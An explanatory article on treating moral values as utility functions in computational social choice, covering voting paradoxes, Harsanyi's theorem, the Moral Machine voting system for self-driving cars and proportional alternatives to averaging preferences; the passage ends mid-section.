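# Moral and Human Values as Utility Functions in Computational Social Choice

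## Values as utility functions, and how many people's values are combined

Computational social choice is a field between computer science and economics that studies procedures, such as elections, for turning many people's preferences into a collective decision. From about 2016, several research groups began to apply the same tools to moral questions, such as whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, or which patient should receive a donated kidney. They represent each person's values as a utility function, a rule that gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options the person prefers or judges better. An algorithm then combines these functions to make a decision.

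### What the numbers carry

A person might prefer a concert to a film and a film to an evening at home. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent those preferences, and so do 100, 2 and 1, because both sets put the options in the right order. Economists call a utility function ordinal when its numbers represent only the order of the options.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), an ordinal utility function can represent a person's preferences only if they are complete (the person can compare any two options, ties allowed) and transitive (someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). Moral preferences may be incomplete. For example, someone may be unable to say whether the death of two acquaintances would be worse than the death of one friend. No ordinal utility function then represents their view, although a survey that forces an answer will still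 produce a number.

A cardinal function also shows how large the differences between options are. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed the standard way to measure these differences using gambles. An experimenter offers the person a choice between the film for certain and a lottery that gives the concert with probability p and the evening at home otherwise, then varies p until the person has no preference. If that happens at p = 0.7, and the concert is assigned a utility of 1 and the evening at home 0, the film has a utility of 0.7. The film is then closer to the concert than to the evening at home, which the ranking alone could not show. The zero point and the size of the unit remain arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

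### From choices to utilities

Systems that learn moral values mostly infer utilities from pairwise comparisons, which ask a person to choose between two options, and seldom from lotteries. Since people do not always give the same answer to the same question, the usual tool is a random utility model. It gives each option a fixed utility plus random noise, and assumes the person picks whichever option has the higher total at that moment. The gap between two options' fixed utilities can then be inferred from the probability that a person picks one over the other.

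One common version is the Thurstone-Mosteller model, in which the noise follows a normal distribution. Another is the Bradley-Terry model, in which each option has a positive score, and a person chooses an option with score a over one with score b with probability a/(a+b).

Suppose a person chooses A over B in 80 of 100 comparisons. Under Thurstone-Mosteller, the utility of A is higher than that of B by 0.84 standard deviations of the difference between the two noise terms, because a normal variable with mean 0.84 and standard deviation 1 is positive 80 per cent of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the scores a and b satisfy a/(a+b) = 0.8, so a is four times b. The utilities are the natural logarithms of the scores, so they differ by ln 4, or about 1.39. The two differences are in different units but lead to similar predictions. If the same person also chooses B over C 80 per cent of the time,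 Thurstone-Mosteller gives a 95 per cent chance of choosing A over C, and Bradley-Terry gives 94 per cent.

Such a difference measures how reliably one option is chosen over another. Treating it as a measure of how much anyone cares requires a further assumption. For example, if 80 out of 100 people always choose A and the other 20 always choose B, a single model fitted to all their answers gives the same difference of 0.84, even though nobody wavered.

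### Voting rules and Arrow's theorem

A voting rule turns many people's rankings into a collective choice. The Borda count, for example, gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it, then adds up the option's points across all voters.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three voters rank A, B, C | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Two voters rank B, C, A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B wins under the Borda count because no voter ranks it last, although three of the five voters put A first. Removing C, which had no chance of winning, changes the winner to A, with three points to B's two.

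Majority voting has a different trouble, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Let three people rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. A majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A, so the group goes round in a circle. (The Borda count gives each option three points here and settles nothing.)

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule avoids all such trouble. Take at least three options and let people hold any rankings they like. No rule can then always deliver a complete and transitive collective ranking while meeting three conditions:

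- if everyone ranks A above B, the collective ranking does too;
- the collective order of A and B depends only on how people order A and B, whatever they think of C;
- no single person's ranking dictates the result.

The Borda count fails the condition about C, as the example with five voters showed. Arrow's rules use only rankings, which don't show how strong a preference is or how one person's utility compares with another's. The theorem therefore excludes interpersonal comparison, which means treating different people's utility numbers as being on the same scale.

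Taking strength of preference into account would resolve Condorcet's cycle. If two people only slightly prefer B to C and the third strongly prefers C, then C may be the best choice. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that somebody then has to measure these strengths and compare them between people.

Asking people for numerical judgments creates its own paradoxes. In the lecture slides *Social Choice for Moral AI*, Conitzer imagines three people who judge environmental harms. They say how many gallons of petrol are as bad as one bag of landfill trash (2, 1 and 3), how many square metres of cleared forest are as bad as one gallon (100, 300 and 200), and how many square metres are as bad as one bag (200, 300 and 600). Each person's first two answers multiply to give the third, but the medians, 2, 200 and 300, are inconsistent because 2 times 200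 is 400. A rule that picks the consistent set of numbers closest to everyone's answers removes the contradiction, but if it measures closeness by subtraction, its result changes when the forest area is restated in square centimetres. Measuring closeness between logarithms fixes this too, and gives 2, 200 and 400.

### Harsanyi's theorem and two kinds of preference

The economist John Harsanyi allowed cardinal utilities from the start. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, trace his theory to two papers from 1953 and 1955, in which he built a measure of social welfare from von Neumann and Morgenstern's then-new decision theory. The 1955 paper, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, contains the aggregation theorem.

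Molavi Vasséi's *Bayesian Rationality, Equiprobability, and Rule Utilitarianism as a Cooperative Game* gives three conditions that look mild. Everyone's personal preferences are rational in the sense of expected utility theory, so are the moral preferences that judge society as a whole, and the moral preferences respect unanimity among the individuals. Together, these conditions imply that the moral preferences have a utility function that is a weighted average of the individual utility functions.

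If everybody is indifferent between two situations, unanimity requires the moral judgement to be indifferent too, so social utility can depend only on the individual utilities. If a fair coin decides between two situations, each individual's expected utility is halfway between its values in those situations, and social utility must likewise be halfway between its own two values. The same reasoning applies to other probabilities, with the corresponding weighted average in place of the halfway point. Social utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant.

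The theorem does not determine the weights. The unit of a person's utility is arbitrary, so doubling all of that person's numbers and halving their weight changes nothing. To say that everyone counts equally, one must first express everyone's utility in the same unit, which is an interpersonal comparison. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) distinguishes comparisons of utility differences from comparisons of utility levels. Adding utilities requires comparing differences, such as whether one person gains more from a change than another loses. John Rawls's principle of favouring the worst-off, in its utility version, requires comparing levels, because one has to know who is worst off.

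Many economists held that comparing utility between people is meaningless, since nobody can look into another mind. Harsanyi replied that people make such comparisons every day, for instance when deciding which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket. In his account, a person's utility depends on their resources and psychological traits, through laws that are the same for everyone. We know those laws poorly and will make mistakes, but a comparison can be mistaken and still be meaningful. He expected the largest mistakes about people whose cultural and social background is very different from our own, and surveys of moral values that span many countries include such people. Harsanyi also disputed an objection, raised by both Arrow and Rawls, that numbers derived from gambles express only a person's attitude to gambling, which has no moral weight.

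Harsanyi also held that each person has two sets of preferences. Personal preferences guide what they choose, and ethical preferences are the judgements they make as an impartial observer who might turn out to be anyone in society. If the observer has an equal chance of being each person, the observer's expected utility is the plain average of everyone's utilities. The forum post *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* quotes his claim that this gives equal weights "without any additional ethical postulates". The observer must still put other people's utilities on one scale.

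The distinction matters for any system that asks people for moral judgements. Harsanyi started from personal preferences and arrived at one person's ethical preferences; in Molavi Vasséi's statement of the theorem, each moral agent has a separate social welfare function. Survey answers about what a car ought to do are already ethical preferences. A designer can still add them up mathematically, but Harsanyi's reason for adding, that each number represents how well somebody's life goes, no longer applies. The designer needs another reason, such as giving everyone an equal say.

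### How research on AI took up these tools

Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016), in *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, anticipated people and machines making decisions together and warned that aggregating preferences alone can select an outcome that follows no ethical principle. They proposed combining preferences with moral values, ethical principles and safety limits. Basic ethical laws would be hard constraints, which an option either satisfies or violates. Other principles would be soft constraints, which can be satisfied to different degrees and which a good overall result can override. For uncertain situations, they suggested limiting the probability of breaking an ethical law.

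They left open whether a system could treat ethical principles as the preferences of an additional, fictitious voter. They also noted that an election usually has many voters and a few candidates with no inner structure, whereas a machine may have few people to consult and a vast number of options, each a combination of features. Nobody could rank that many options one by one, so utility functions defined over features suit the machine's situation.

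*Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) outlines a more concrete method. Researchers describe each dilemma by its morally relevant features, such as the expected number of deaths, who was at fault, or how urgently a patient needs a kidney. They then ask people which actions are right and train a model on the answers. Where people disagree, models of several people's moral values can vote over the options, or the system can use only the values that all of them share. Later groups followed this suggestion, including one that built a voting system from the Moral Machine data. The approach became known as virtual democracy, in which learned models vote in place of people who can't be consulted on every decision.

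Conitzer and colleagues argued that a machine trained on human judgements might do better morally than any individual, because combining many people's views can cancel out one person's idiosyncratic mistakes. They were answering critics who had objected that such a machine could at best equal human morality. Their argument is plausible for mistakes that differ from person to person, but voting will not remove a prejudice that most of the voters share.

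They also raised a difficulty about what such a system should aim to do. The wording of a dilemma, and even its place in a series, changes how people answer. A system meant to predict human judgements would have to reproduce those effects, whereas one meant to judge coherently might have to avoid them. Both papers set out a programme of research, and neither tested a vote among learned moral models.

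### Whose values, measured how, combined how

The programme appeals to engineers who do not want to impose their own ethics on everyone else. Seth Baum argues that they cannot avoid doing so, because society has no single aggregate view. Anyone who builds such a system must make three choices before it can run.

**Standing** is the question of whose values count. If a car learns its driving style from its occupants, the people who live with its pollution have no standing. Excluding children under 15 leaves out about a quarter of humanity. The stakes are larger when deciding whether to count future generations, animals and perhaps AI systems.

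**Measurement** concerns how to find out what those values are, and different methods give different answers. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The rates ran from minus 6 per cent, which makes the future count for more than the present, to infinity, which makes it count for nothing. Methods can also disagree about a single person, such as an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that observes her driving will speed, while one that gives her a questionnaire will save energy, and either could be said to follow her true values.

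**Aggregation** is the question of how to combine the measured values. Voting paradoxes are one difficulty. Another is that some people hold what psychologists call protected values, which they refuse to trade against anything. If one person thinks heavy pollution is categorically wrong and another thinks restricting driving is categorically wrong, a cardinal measure may assign infinite strength to both of these opposing values. Capping the numbers makes the calculation possible but misrepresents both people.

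Baum concludes that the case for letting society decide is weaker than it looks. He grants that designers who build in a fixed moral theory face some of the same questions, especially about standing, so his argument is more an objection to the hope of neutrality than to voting. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) adds that people can tamper with all three choices, for example by asking loaded questions or granting standing only to allies. Baum noted at the time that few such systems were in use, and that these were mainly for research.

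### Combining people, values and moral theories

Disagreement between people is only one of the things that a moral decision has to resolve. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, separate social aggregation, which combines the views of different people, from value aggregation, which combines the considerations that bear on a decision within one point of view, and from uncertainty aggregation, which combines verdicts across possible facts and across moral theories. (Kevin Baum and Seth Baum are different authors.)

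Their running example is a content filter that must decide whether to censor a post with the war photograph known as "Napalm Girl". The picture shows a naked child, is in the public domain and is a historical document. Censoring the post does well on protecting children, badly on preserving history, and is neutral on public access. Leaving it up does badly on protecting children and well on the other two. Even before anyone votes, the answer depends on the rule used to combine these judgements. If one counts the favourable marks, leaving the post up wins by two to one. If one instead judges each option by its single most decisive factor, and takes history as decisive against censoring and the child's dignity as decisive against leaving the post up, both options come out negative and tie.

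The voting paradox can also arise within one person's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. A person prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, and in each comparison finds the balls of the other two colours equally attractive. Her preferences form a cycle, as the three voters' did. Steedman and Krause showed in 1986 that no rule for deriving a person's overall preferences from rankings on separate aspects can meet four plausible conditions and always give a complete and transitive result. One can instead assign each aspect a cardinal utility and take a weighted sum, but this requires the aspects to contribute independently of one another.

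Baum and Slavkovik combine moral theories using expected value. They multiply the score that each theory gives an option by the probability that the theory is right, then add the results. This raises the same problem with units as combining different people's values. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.6 to a theory that scores A at 1 and B at 0, and 0.4 to a theory that scores A at 0 and B at 2. A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.8. B wins because the less probable theory uses larger numbers, but nothing in either theory shows that a point in one is worth the same as a point in the other.

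Much work on aligning AI uses social aggregation, such as voting, to avoid having to settle how to weigh values like privacy and historical truth. Baum and Slavkovik reply that the moral choices remain but become harder to see. Each participant has weighed the values in their own way, and the designers must still decide who takes part, how to represent the answers and which procedure to use. Some matters may not belong to the group. For example, a person who wants her own phone to block nude images has a claim that a majority's taste should not override.

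They ask designers to state the moral assumptions in the voting procedure and keep them open to challenge, but they do not reject voting. Their argument is conceptual and largely persuasive. Voting still has a modest defence, because people who will never agree about privacy may still agree on what makes a vote fair.

### Four checks under the name of validation

Researchers who build such a system usually report that they validated it, but "validated" can refer to at least four different tests, and passing one implies little about the others.

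Researchers most often test a utility function by fitting it to some of a person's answers and counting how often it predicts the rest. This held-out accuracy shows whether the function captures a pattern in how that person answers this kind of question. It cannot show whether the answers express the person's considered view, because the function will also predict answers well if the person is careless in a consistent way.

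A system that compresses thousands of individual models into one summary model needs a different test, in which researchers compare the summary model's decision with the one the individual models would reach by voting. High agreement means the compression lost little. But if the individual models misrepresent people, the summary model can match them perfectly and misrepresent people just as badly.

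Asking people the same question more than once tests how reliable their answers are and helps show how accurately a model could predict them. If a person gives their usual answer to a two-way question nine times in ten, independently each time, two of their answers will agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A model that always predicted the usual answer would be right 90 per cent of the time, so an accuracy of 85 per cent is close to the best possible. If the person always gave the same answer, an accuracy of 85 per cent would mean that the model misses something systematic. Consistent answers are not necessarily careful ones, since a person can keep repeating a first impression.

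To test acceptance, the researchers show people the model of their values, or the decisions that follow from it, and ask whether they endorse it. People may reject a model that predicts their choices accurately because they dislike what it reveals about those choices, or accept an inaccurate one because its account of their values is flattering or easy to follow. A charity that lets such models make real decisions needs this kind of consent, which can't be inferred from a model's accuracy.

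## The Moral Machine voting system

In 2017, Conitzer and colleagues suggested that models of people's moral values could vote. The same year, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues presented a system built on that idea for self-driving cars in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. They argued that ethicists have debated moral principles for centuries without agreeing, so programmers have no accepted set of principles to build in, but that society's opinions could serve as an approximation.

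The Moral Machine voting system is intended for a rare emergency in which a car's brakes have failed, no manoeuvre avoids harm, and the law does not determine what the car should do. Researchers collect people's answers to dilemmas, fit a utility function to each person's answers, and merge these functions into one. The car then uses the result to choose what to do.

### A utility function for each visitor

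The answers came from Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and two possible outcomes. In each outcome, one group of characters dies and another survives, and the visitor picks the outcome they prefer. In one dilemma, the visitor chooses between saving pedestrians crossing on a green light, including a female doctor and a cat, and saving passengers, including an elderly couple and a girl. Some dilemmas isolate a single contrast, such as young against old or male against female, while others use random groups.

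A Moral Machine session has 13 dilemmas. The dataset holds 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. The site's creators wanted to learn how people judge such dilemmas. Noothigattu and colleagues published the first use of the data.

The system represents each outcome as 23 numbers, or features. Twenty of these count the victims of each character type, such as man, pregnant woman, male athlete or dog. The other three record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many there are in total.

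Each person has their own Thurstone-Mosteller model, with a weight for each feature. The fixed utility of an outcome is the weighted sum of its features. Suppose a woman's weights are -0.5 for each adult killed, -0.8 for each child killed, and zero for everything else. The death of two adults then has a utility of -1.0, and the death of one child has a utility of -0.8. The difference of 0.2 favours sparing the adults, so she would spare them about 58 per cent of the time.

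In general, a person with the list of weights β picks outcome X over outcome Z with probability Φ(β·(X − Z)). Here β·(X − Z) is the gap between the two weighted sums, and Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below that gap. If the person chose X₁ over Z₁ in the first dilemma, X₂ over Z₂ in the second and so on up to n, the fitting procedure looks for the weights that maximise the log-likelihood:

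L(β) = log Φ(β·(X₁ − Z₁)) + log Φ(β·(X₂ − Z₂)) + … + log Φ(β·(Xₙ − Zₙ))

This function is concave, so a search for its maximum can't get stuck at a lower peak. That makes it practical to fit 1.3 million separate models.

A weighted sum cannot represent some ordinary moral views. Someone may blame an adult but not a child for crossing on red, but the model gives illegal crossing the same weight whoever the victims are.

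The small number of answers is a more serious problem. The total number of victims is the sum of the 20 counts, which leaves 22 independent features, and 14 answers cannot determine 22 weights. Some set of weights will usually reproduce all 14 answers, even if the person clicked at random. Each doubling of those weights raises the likelihood further, so it has no maximum. The size of the fitted weights therefore depends on when the software stops, or on a penalty for large weights that the formula above does not include.

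Noothigattu and colleagues accept that 14 answers may be too few to model each person accurately. They point to later hierarchical models, which assume that people's weights come from a common distribution, so everyone's answers help estimate each person's weights.

### One average voter

A car in an emergency has a fraction of a second to choose, too little time to run 1.3 million models. The researchers therefore merged the models in advance by averaging everyone's weight vectors (each person's list of 23 weights). The car uses the mean weights to compute the utility of each available outcome and picks the outcome with the highest utility.

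Ideally, the merged model would reproduce how opinion is spread across the voters. If the individual models put A above B with an average probability of 0.6, the merged model should too. Noothigattu and colleagues found no straightforward way to do this, so they matched utilities instead. They proved that, of all single Thurstone-Mosteller models, the one with the mean weights comes closest to the average of the voters' utilities. They measured closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one probability distribution is from another.

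Averaging the weights amounts to adding up everyone's utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, so it also requires comparing utilities between people. The model uses noise as the common unit for this comparison. It assumes the noise is equally large for everyone, and so measures each person's utilities in multiples of the noise in that person's own choices.

This procedure can be called voting because the merged model gives a probability to every possible ranking of the options, and one can read these probabilities as the shares of voters who hold each ranking. Any voting rule could then pick a winner. Noothigattu and colleagues used a relation they call swap-dominance to prove that the choice of rule hardly matters for this electorate.

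Option A swap-dominates option B if every ranking with A above B has at least as many supporters as the same ranking with A and B exchanged. In this electorate of 100 voters, A swap-dominates B:

| A above B | Voters | A and B exchanged | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | B, A, C | 20 |
| A, C, B | 20 | B, C, A | 15 |
| C, A, B | 10 | C, B, A | 5 |

The proof concerns voting rules that are monotonic and neutral. Under a monotonic rule, a winning option never loses because some voters ranked it higher, and a losing option never wins because some voters ranked it lower. A neutral rule treats all options alike, so swapping two options on every ballot swaps their results.

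Suppose such a rule elected B and rejected A in this electorate. Now let 10 of the A-B-C voters, 5 of the A-C-B voters and 5 of the C-A-B voters swap A and B on their ballots. B has only moved up and A only down, so by monotonicity B must still win and A must still lose. But the swaps reverse the shares in each row, so the new electorate is the old one with the names A and B exchanged. By neutrality, A should now win and B should lose. This contradiction shows that no monotonic and neutral rule can elect B here without also electing A.

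In a Thurstone-Mosteller model, the option with the higher mean utility swap-dominates the other. For any pair of utility values the two options could draw, the option with the higher mean is at least as likely to draw the higher value as the lower one, because both options have the same noise. The option with the highest mean utility therefore swap-dominates all the others, and every monotonic and neutral rule accepts it as a winner, possibly tied. These rules include the Borda count and plurality, which elects the option with the most first places.

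Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that the Borda count is stable when applied to a Thurstone-Mosteller model, meaning that removing a losing option never changes the winner. Removing C did change the winner in the five-voter election described earlier.

These theorems are correct, but they apply to the merged model, in which one average voter replaces 1.3 million people who disagree with each other. The merged model cannot produce the Condorcet cycles that real disagreement can, because its rankings vary only through noise around a single set of utilities. Choosing a voting rule is easy at this stage because the averaging has already determined whose preferences prevail.

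### Where averaging and voting part

A small example shows how much averaging the voters' weights can affect the result. Two features describe each option, with A as (1, 0) and B as (0, 1). Two voters care only about the first feature, with weights (1, 0), and a third cares only about the second, with weights (0, 4).

| | Weights | Utility of A | Utility of B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
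| Voter 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Voter 2 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Voter 3 | (0, 4) | 0 | 4 | 0.00 |
| Mean weights | (0.67, 1.33) | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.25 |

The mean of the three voters' probabilities is about 0.56, so A would win a vote among their models. But the mean weights give B the higher utility, so the car would choose B. The swap-dominance theorem does not prevent two of the three people from being outvoted in this way, because it applies only to the bottom row, where every monotonic and neutral rule also picks B.

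The third voter prevails because she is more consistent. With weights of (0, 4), she would choose B more than 99.99 per cent of the time, while the other two would each choose A only 84 per cent of the time. People who answer more consistently have longer weight vectors, so averaging gives them more influence.

Giving inconsistent voters less influence has some merit. A visitor who clicks through the dilemmas without reading them will give erratic answers, and a good fit to enough of those answers would produce a short weight vector that barely affects the mean. But the model measures consistency only against a weighted sum of its own features. A person who always saves the passengers therefore looks perfectly consistent, while someone who may have thought harder looks erratic if she weighs the circumstances in a way the features do not capture. With only 14 answers per voter, the length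 of a fitted vector is a poor measure of consistency in any case.

Rescaling every voter's weights to length one before averaging would remove the effect. The three voters' mean weights would then be (0.67, 0.33), and A would win. Rescaling is also a choice about interpersonal comparison, since it treats everyone's preferences as equally strong overall.

### What the accuracy figures compare

Noothigattu and colleagues tested the fitting step on artificial voters with known weights. In each test, they took five options described by 10 features and checked whether the fitted models of 20 voters produced the same Borda winner as the true models. The winners matched in 84.3 per cent of cases with 30 comparisons per voter and in 92.4 per cent with 100.

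In additional tests, accuracy at 30 comparisons fell to 74.6 per cent when there were 20 features instead of 10. The Moral Machine data are harder still, with 23 features and about 14 comparisons per person. Doubling the number of voters to 40 raised accuracy at 30 comparisons from 84.3 to 89.3 per cent, which suggests that errors in individual models partly cancel out. With 1.3 million voters, they may cancel much further. However, the artificial voters decided by a weighted sum plus noise, so these tests could not detect errors that arise because real people decide in some other way.

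The researchers used the Moral Machine data to test only the merging step. They generated 3,000 dilemmas and compared the merged model's choice with the Borda winner among the individual models. Polling all 1.3 million models would have taken too long, so they repeatedly drew a voter at random and then a ranking from that voter's model. The two methods agreed in 98.2 per cent of dilemmas with two options, and agreement fell gradually to 95.1 per cent with ten.

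Both sides of this comparison use the same fitted models, so it does not test the models against human verdicts. But the high agreement indicates that conflicts like the one in the three-voter example rarely decide the outcome in these data.

The researchers explain that they could not repeat the first kind of test on real data because nobody knows which option the 1.3 million people would choose collectively. That is true of collective choices, but they could still have measured the individual models' accuracy on held-out data.

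### What averaging does to a minority

A high rate of agreement across all dilemmas can hide a group that loses whenever it disagrees with the rest. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines this possibility mathematically. It assumes a population of two groups, in which everyone in a group has the same weight vector and all vectors have length one, so consistency has no effect.

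The angle between the two groups' vectors measures how much they disagree. If the outcomes to compare are spread evenly in all directions, two vectors at an angle of 90 degrees disagree about half of all pairs, and opposite vectors disagree about every pair. The minority's share of victories in disputed cases has a simple formula. It is the angle between the average vector and the majority's vector, divided by the angle between the two groups' vectors. For a minority of 30 per cent, the formula gives these results:

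| Angle between the groups | Pairs in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The minority always wins less than its 30 per cent share, and it does worst when the two groups disagree most. When their vectors point in opposite directions, the minority's weights shorten the average vector without changing its direction, so the car follows the majority in every case.

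Feffer and colleagues then asked what happens if people misreport their values to shift the average. In their model, a minority of 30 per cent can turn the average by at most 25 degrees, and the majority can always turn it back. If the majority's true vector is (1, 0) and the minority's best report is (0, 1), the majority can exaggerate its opposition by reporting (0.90, -0.43). With 70 per cent of the weight on the majority, the average is then (0.63, 0), which points in the same direction as the majority's true vector.

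Neither group can now gain by changing its report alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority wins every dispute in any such equilibrium where groups do not randomise. If the groups are almost diametrically opposed, more than about 155 degrees apart in this example, no such equilibrium exists, and at least one group always has a reason to change its report.

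The assumptions in the analysis favour clean results. Real groups are not uniform, and visitors to Moral Machine answered dilemmas and could not report weights directly. They also had little reason to answer strategically on a research website, though people whose answers would determine how real cars behave might have more. The analysis also leaves out one opportunity for strategic voting. The actual system does not fix the length of the vectors, so a voter could gain influence by answering every dilemma according to one rigid rule.

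Other ways of combining the vectors also have faults. Taking the median of each weight separately prevents any individual from gaining by lying, but with two internally uniform groups the median of every weight is the majority's value, so the minority loses every dispute even when everyone is honest. Drawing one person at random and applying that person's weights to everybody encourages honesty and gives the minority a proportional chance, but few people would want a lottery to decide the ethics of every car on the road. Feffer and colleagues would rather see discussion among the people affected alongside any vote.

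### Proportional alternatives

Two later groups looked for better ways to combine preferences. In *The End Justifies the Mean*, Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) kept a single fixed weight vector but replaced the ordinary mean, which minimises the squared distances to the voters' vectors, with an angular mean, which minimises the squared angles. If two groups of voters have vectors 150 degrees apart and the minority makes up 30 per cent, the angular mean lies 45 degrees from the majority's vector. The minority then wins 30 per cent of disputes, compared with 13 per cent under the ordinary mean.

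They proved that, for any number of groups, each group agrees in the long run with at least its proportional share of all pairwise rankings. A group making up 20 per cent of the population would agree with at least 20 per cent of the rankings. This guarantee counts undisputed pairs as well as disputed ones, so it is fairly weak for a group that agrees with everyone else most of the time. The proof requires the options to be spread evenly in all directions, although the method still worked in experiments without that condition.

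Baharav and colleagues also tried five methods of combining preferences on three real datasets, including Moral Machine. The voters in all three had fairly similar weights, and every method easily gave each group its share. The methods' results differed only after the researchers selected subsets with more disagreement, where the angular mean did considerably better than the ordinary mean. The tyranny of the majority is therefore a smaller problem in the Moral Machine data as collected than it could be in theory. A more divided population or more divisive dilemmas would make it a larger one.

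Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, dropped the fixed weights. They observed that if the same 51 per cent of voters agree in every round, majority voting lets them decide every round. Their rules aim to let a group that always agrees decide a share of the rounds proportional to its size. One of the rules works round by round, so a system could use it without knowing future cases.

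In the Moral Machine voting system, each country has a model trained on its Moral Machine answers, and these models vote on new dilemmas. The vote was compared with a single global model trained on an equal number of answers from every country. Unless the countries already had very similar preferences, the vote satisfied them much more equally than the global model did.

Chandak and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that proportional voting could avoid the problem that Feffer and colleagues identified. However, proportional voting protects countries, and the views of a minority within a country may already be missing from the national model. A proportional rule may also decide two identical crash cases differently because one side won the previous dispute. That would be hard to explain to a victim's family, although taking turns is reasonable when a university department is hiring.

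*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) also treats countries as voters. It fits a Bradley-Terry model with 24 features to each country's answers and excludes countries with fewer than 1,000 complete scenarios, leaving 137 voters. It then compares policies on 10,000 random dilemmas whose features take values between -1 and 1. Such tests are useful for studying voting methods, but the dilemmas do not describe recognisable accidents. Giving each country one vote also makes a person in a small country count for more than a person in a large one.

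### Manipulation beyond the ballot

The strategic voters that Feffer and colleagues imagined only misreport their values. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed that under common conditions no voting rule can remove the incentive to misreport. Seth Baum uses "manipulation" more broadly, for any action that changes society's aggregate values in a direction the actor prefers.

Baum notes that several ways of building such a system are ethically defensible, so designers can work out which one would give the result they want and then cite the principle behind it. The Moral Machine system's designers could count visitors equally or countries equally, rescale the weight vectors or leave them alone, and use a mean or a median. There is a respectable argument for each option, and an outsider could not tell from that argument why the designers chose it.

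Outsiders can also interfere by hacking the system to add or delete votes, deceiving the designers, or changing who takes part and what those people believe. A website open to everyone is an easy target for an organised campaign. Baum's most serious examples involve violence, because a system that follows the values of everyone now alive will move towards the values of a group that kills its opponents. He argues that past violence already has this effect, since genocide has reduced the number of Indigenous people, who tend to place more value on nature and future generations.

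Some manipulation under this definition is welcome, since teaching ethics and arguing in public also change what people value. Designers therefore need a standard for telling good influence from bad. Baum argues that they cannot take this standard from society's aggregate values, because manipulation helps shape those values.

He sees little need to protect research systems that affect nobody, but recommends watching for when they begin to matter. One of his remedies is to give priority to a separate ethical standard, such as maximising people's wellbeing, and let society's votes decide where little wellbeing is at stake. Noothigattu and colleagues similarly propose adding legal and ethical principles to their own system over time, with the car following the vote only when the principles don't determine a choice. Giving a principle priority over the vote would limit what a manipulator could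 achieve, but somebody would still have to choose the principle.

### Gender, profession and the choice of features

Some of the system's features are morally doubtful. Its character types distinguish men from women and single out doctors, executives and athletes. If most respondents would rather save a doctor than someone with no listed profession, the merged model will learn that preference and the car will act on it.

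Noothigattu and colleagues raise this objection themselves, asking whether gender and profession should help determine who lives and who dies. They also object that the features are too coarse, since each dilemma presents certain death, while a real car would face probabilities and degrees of injury. They respond that choosing features will be a major issue for any approach to ethics based on machine learning. They regard at least some of the system's limitations as faults of a first version that others could correct.

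That reply is fair on technical grounds. A designer could give male and female doctors the same weight, or merge all the professions into a single adult type, without changing the rest of the method. But the designer would then be overruling the respondents on a moral question, and the system was meant to leave such questions to them. Keeping the features is no more neutral, because the questionnaire's dilemmas prompt people to consider gender by putting men on one side and women on the other.

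The format makes this worse because a visitor who thinks gender should not matter still has to choose one of the two outcomes in each dilemma. If she chooses at random, gender would get a weight near zero over many answers. But in a session of 13 dilemmas, she may see only one or two that compare men with women, so the fitted model can show a gender preference that she does not have.

The accidental preferences should largely cancel out across a million such visitors, as Noothigattu and colleagues expect careless answers to do, but widely shared preferences will remain. The respondents were never asked whether a car should act on those preferences, since they only chose the outcome they preferred in each dilemma.

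## Inferring shared moral principles behind individual choices

The Moral Machine voting system fits a separate model to each visitor, so it must infer each person's values from about 14 answers. Someone getting to know a new colleague has just as little information, but she can assume that he probably cares about his family and dislikes being cheated, because most people do. Two models developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology similarly assume that people judge by a small set of shared principles, and that members of a group give those principles similar weights.

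### A utility function that includes other people

In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) tried to explain how children learn whose interests matter and how much. Children see adults help a brother or ignore a stranger, but seldom hear the general rule behind these choices. They still learn to make judgements about people they have never met.

The model gives each person a number for their own welfare. A purely selfish person would maximise that number alone. Anyone else has a utility function that includes other people's welfare too:

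utility = (1 − γ) × own welfare + γ × (α₁ × welfare of person 1 + α₂ × welfare of person 2 + …)

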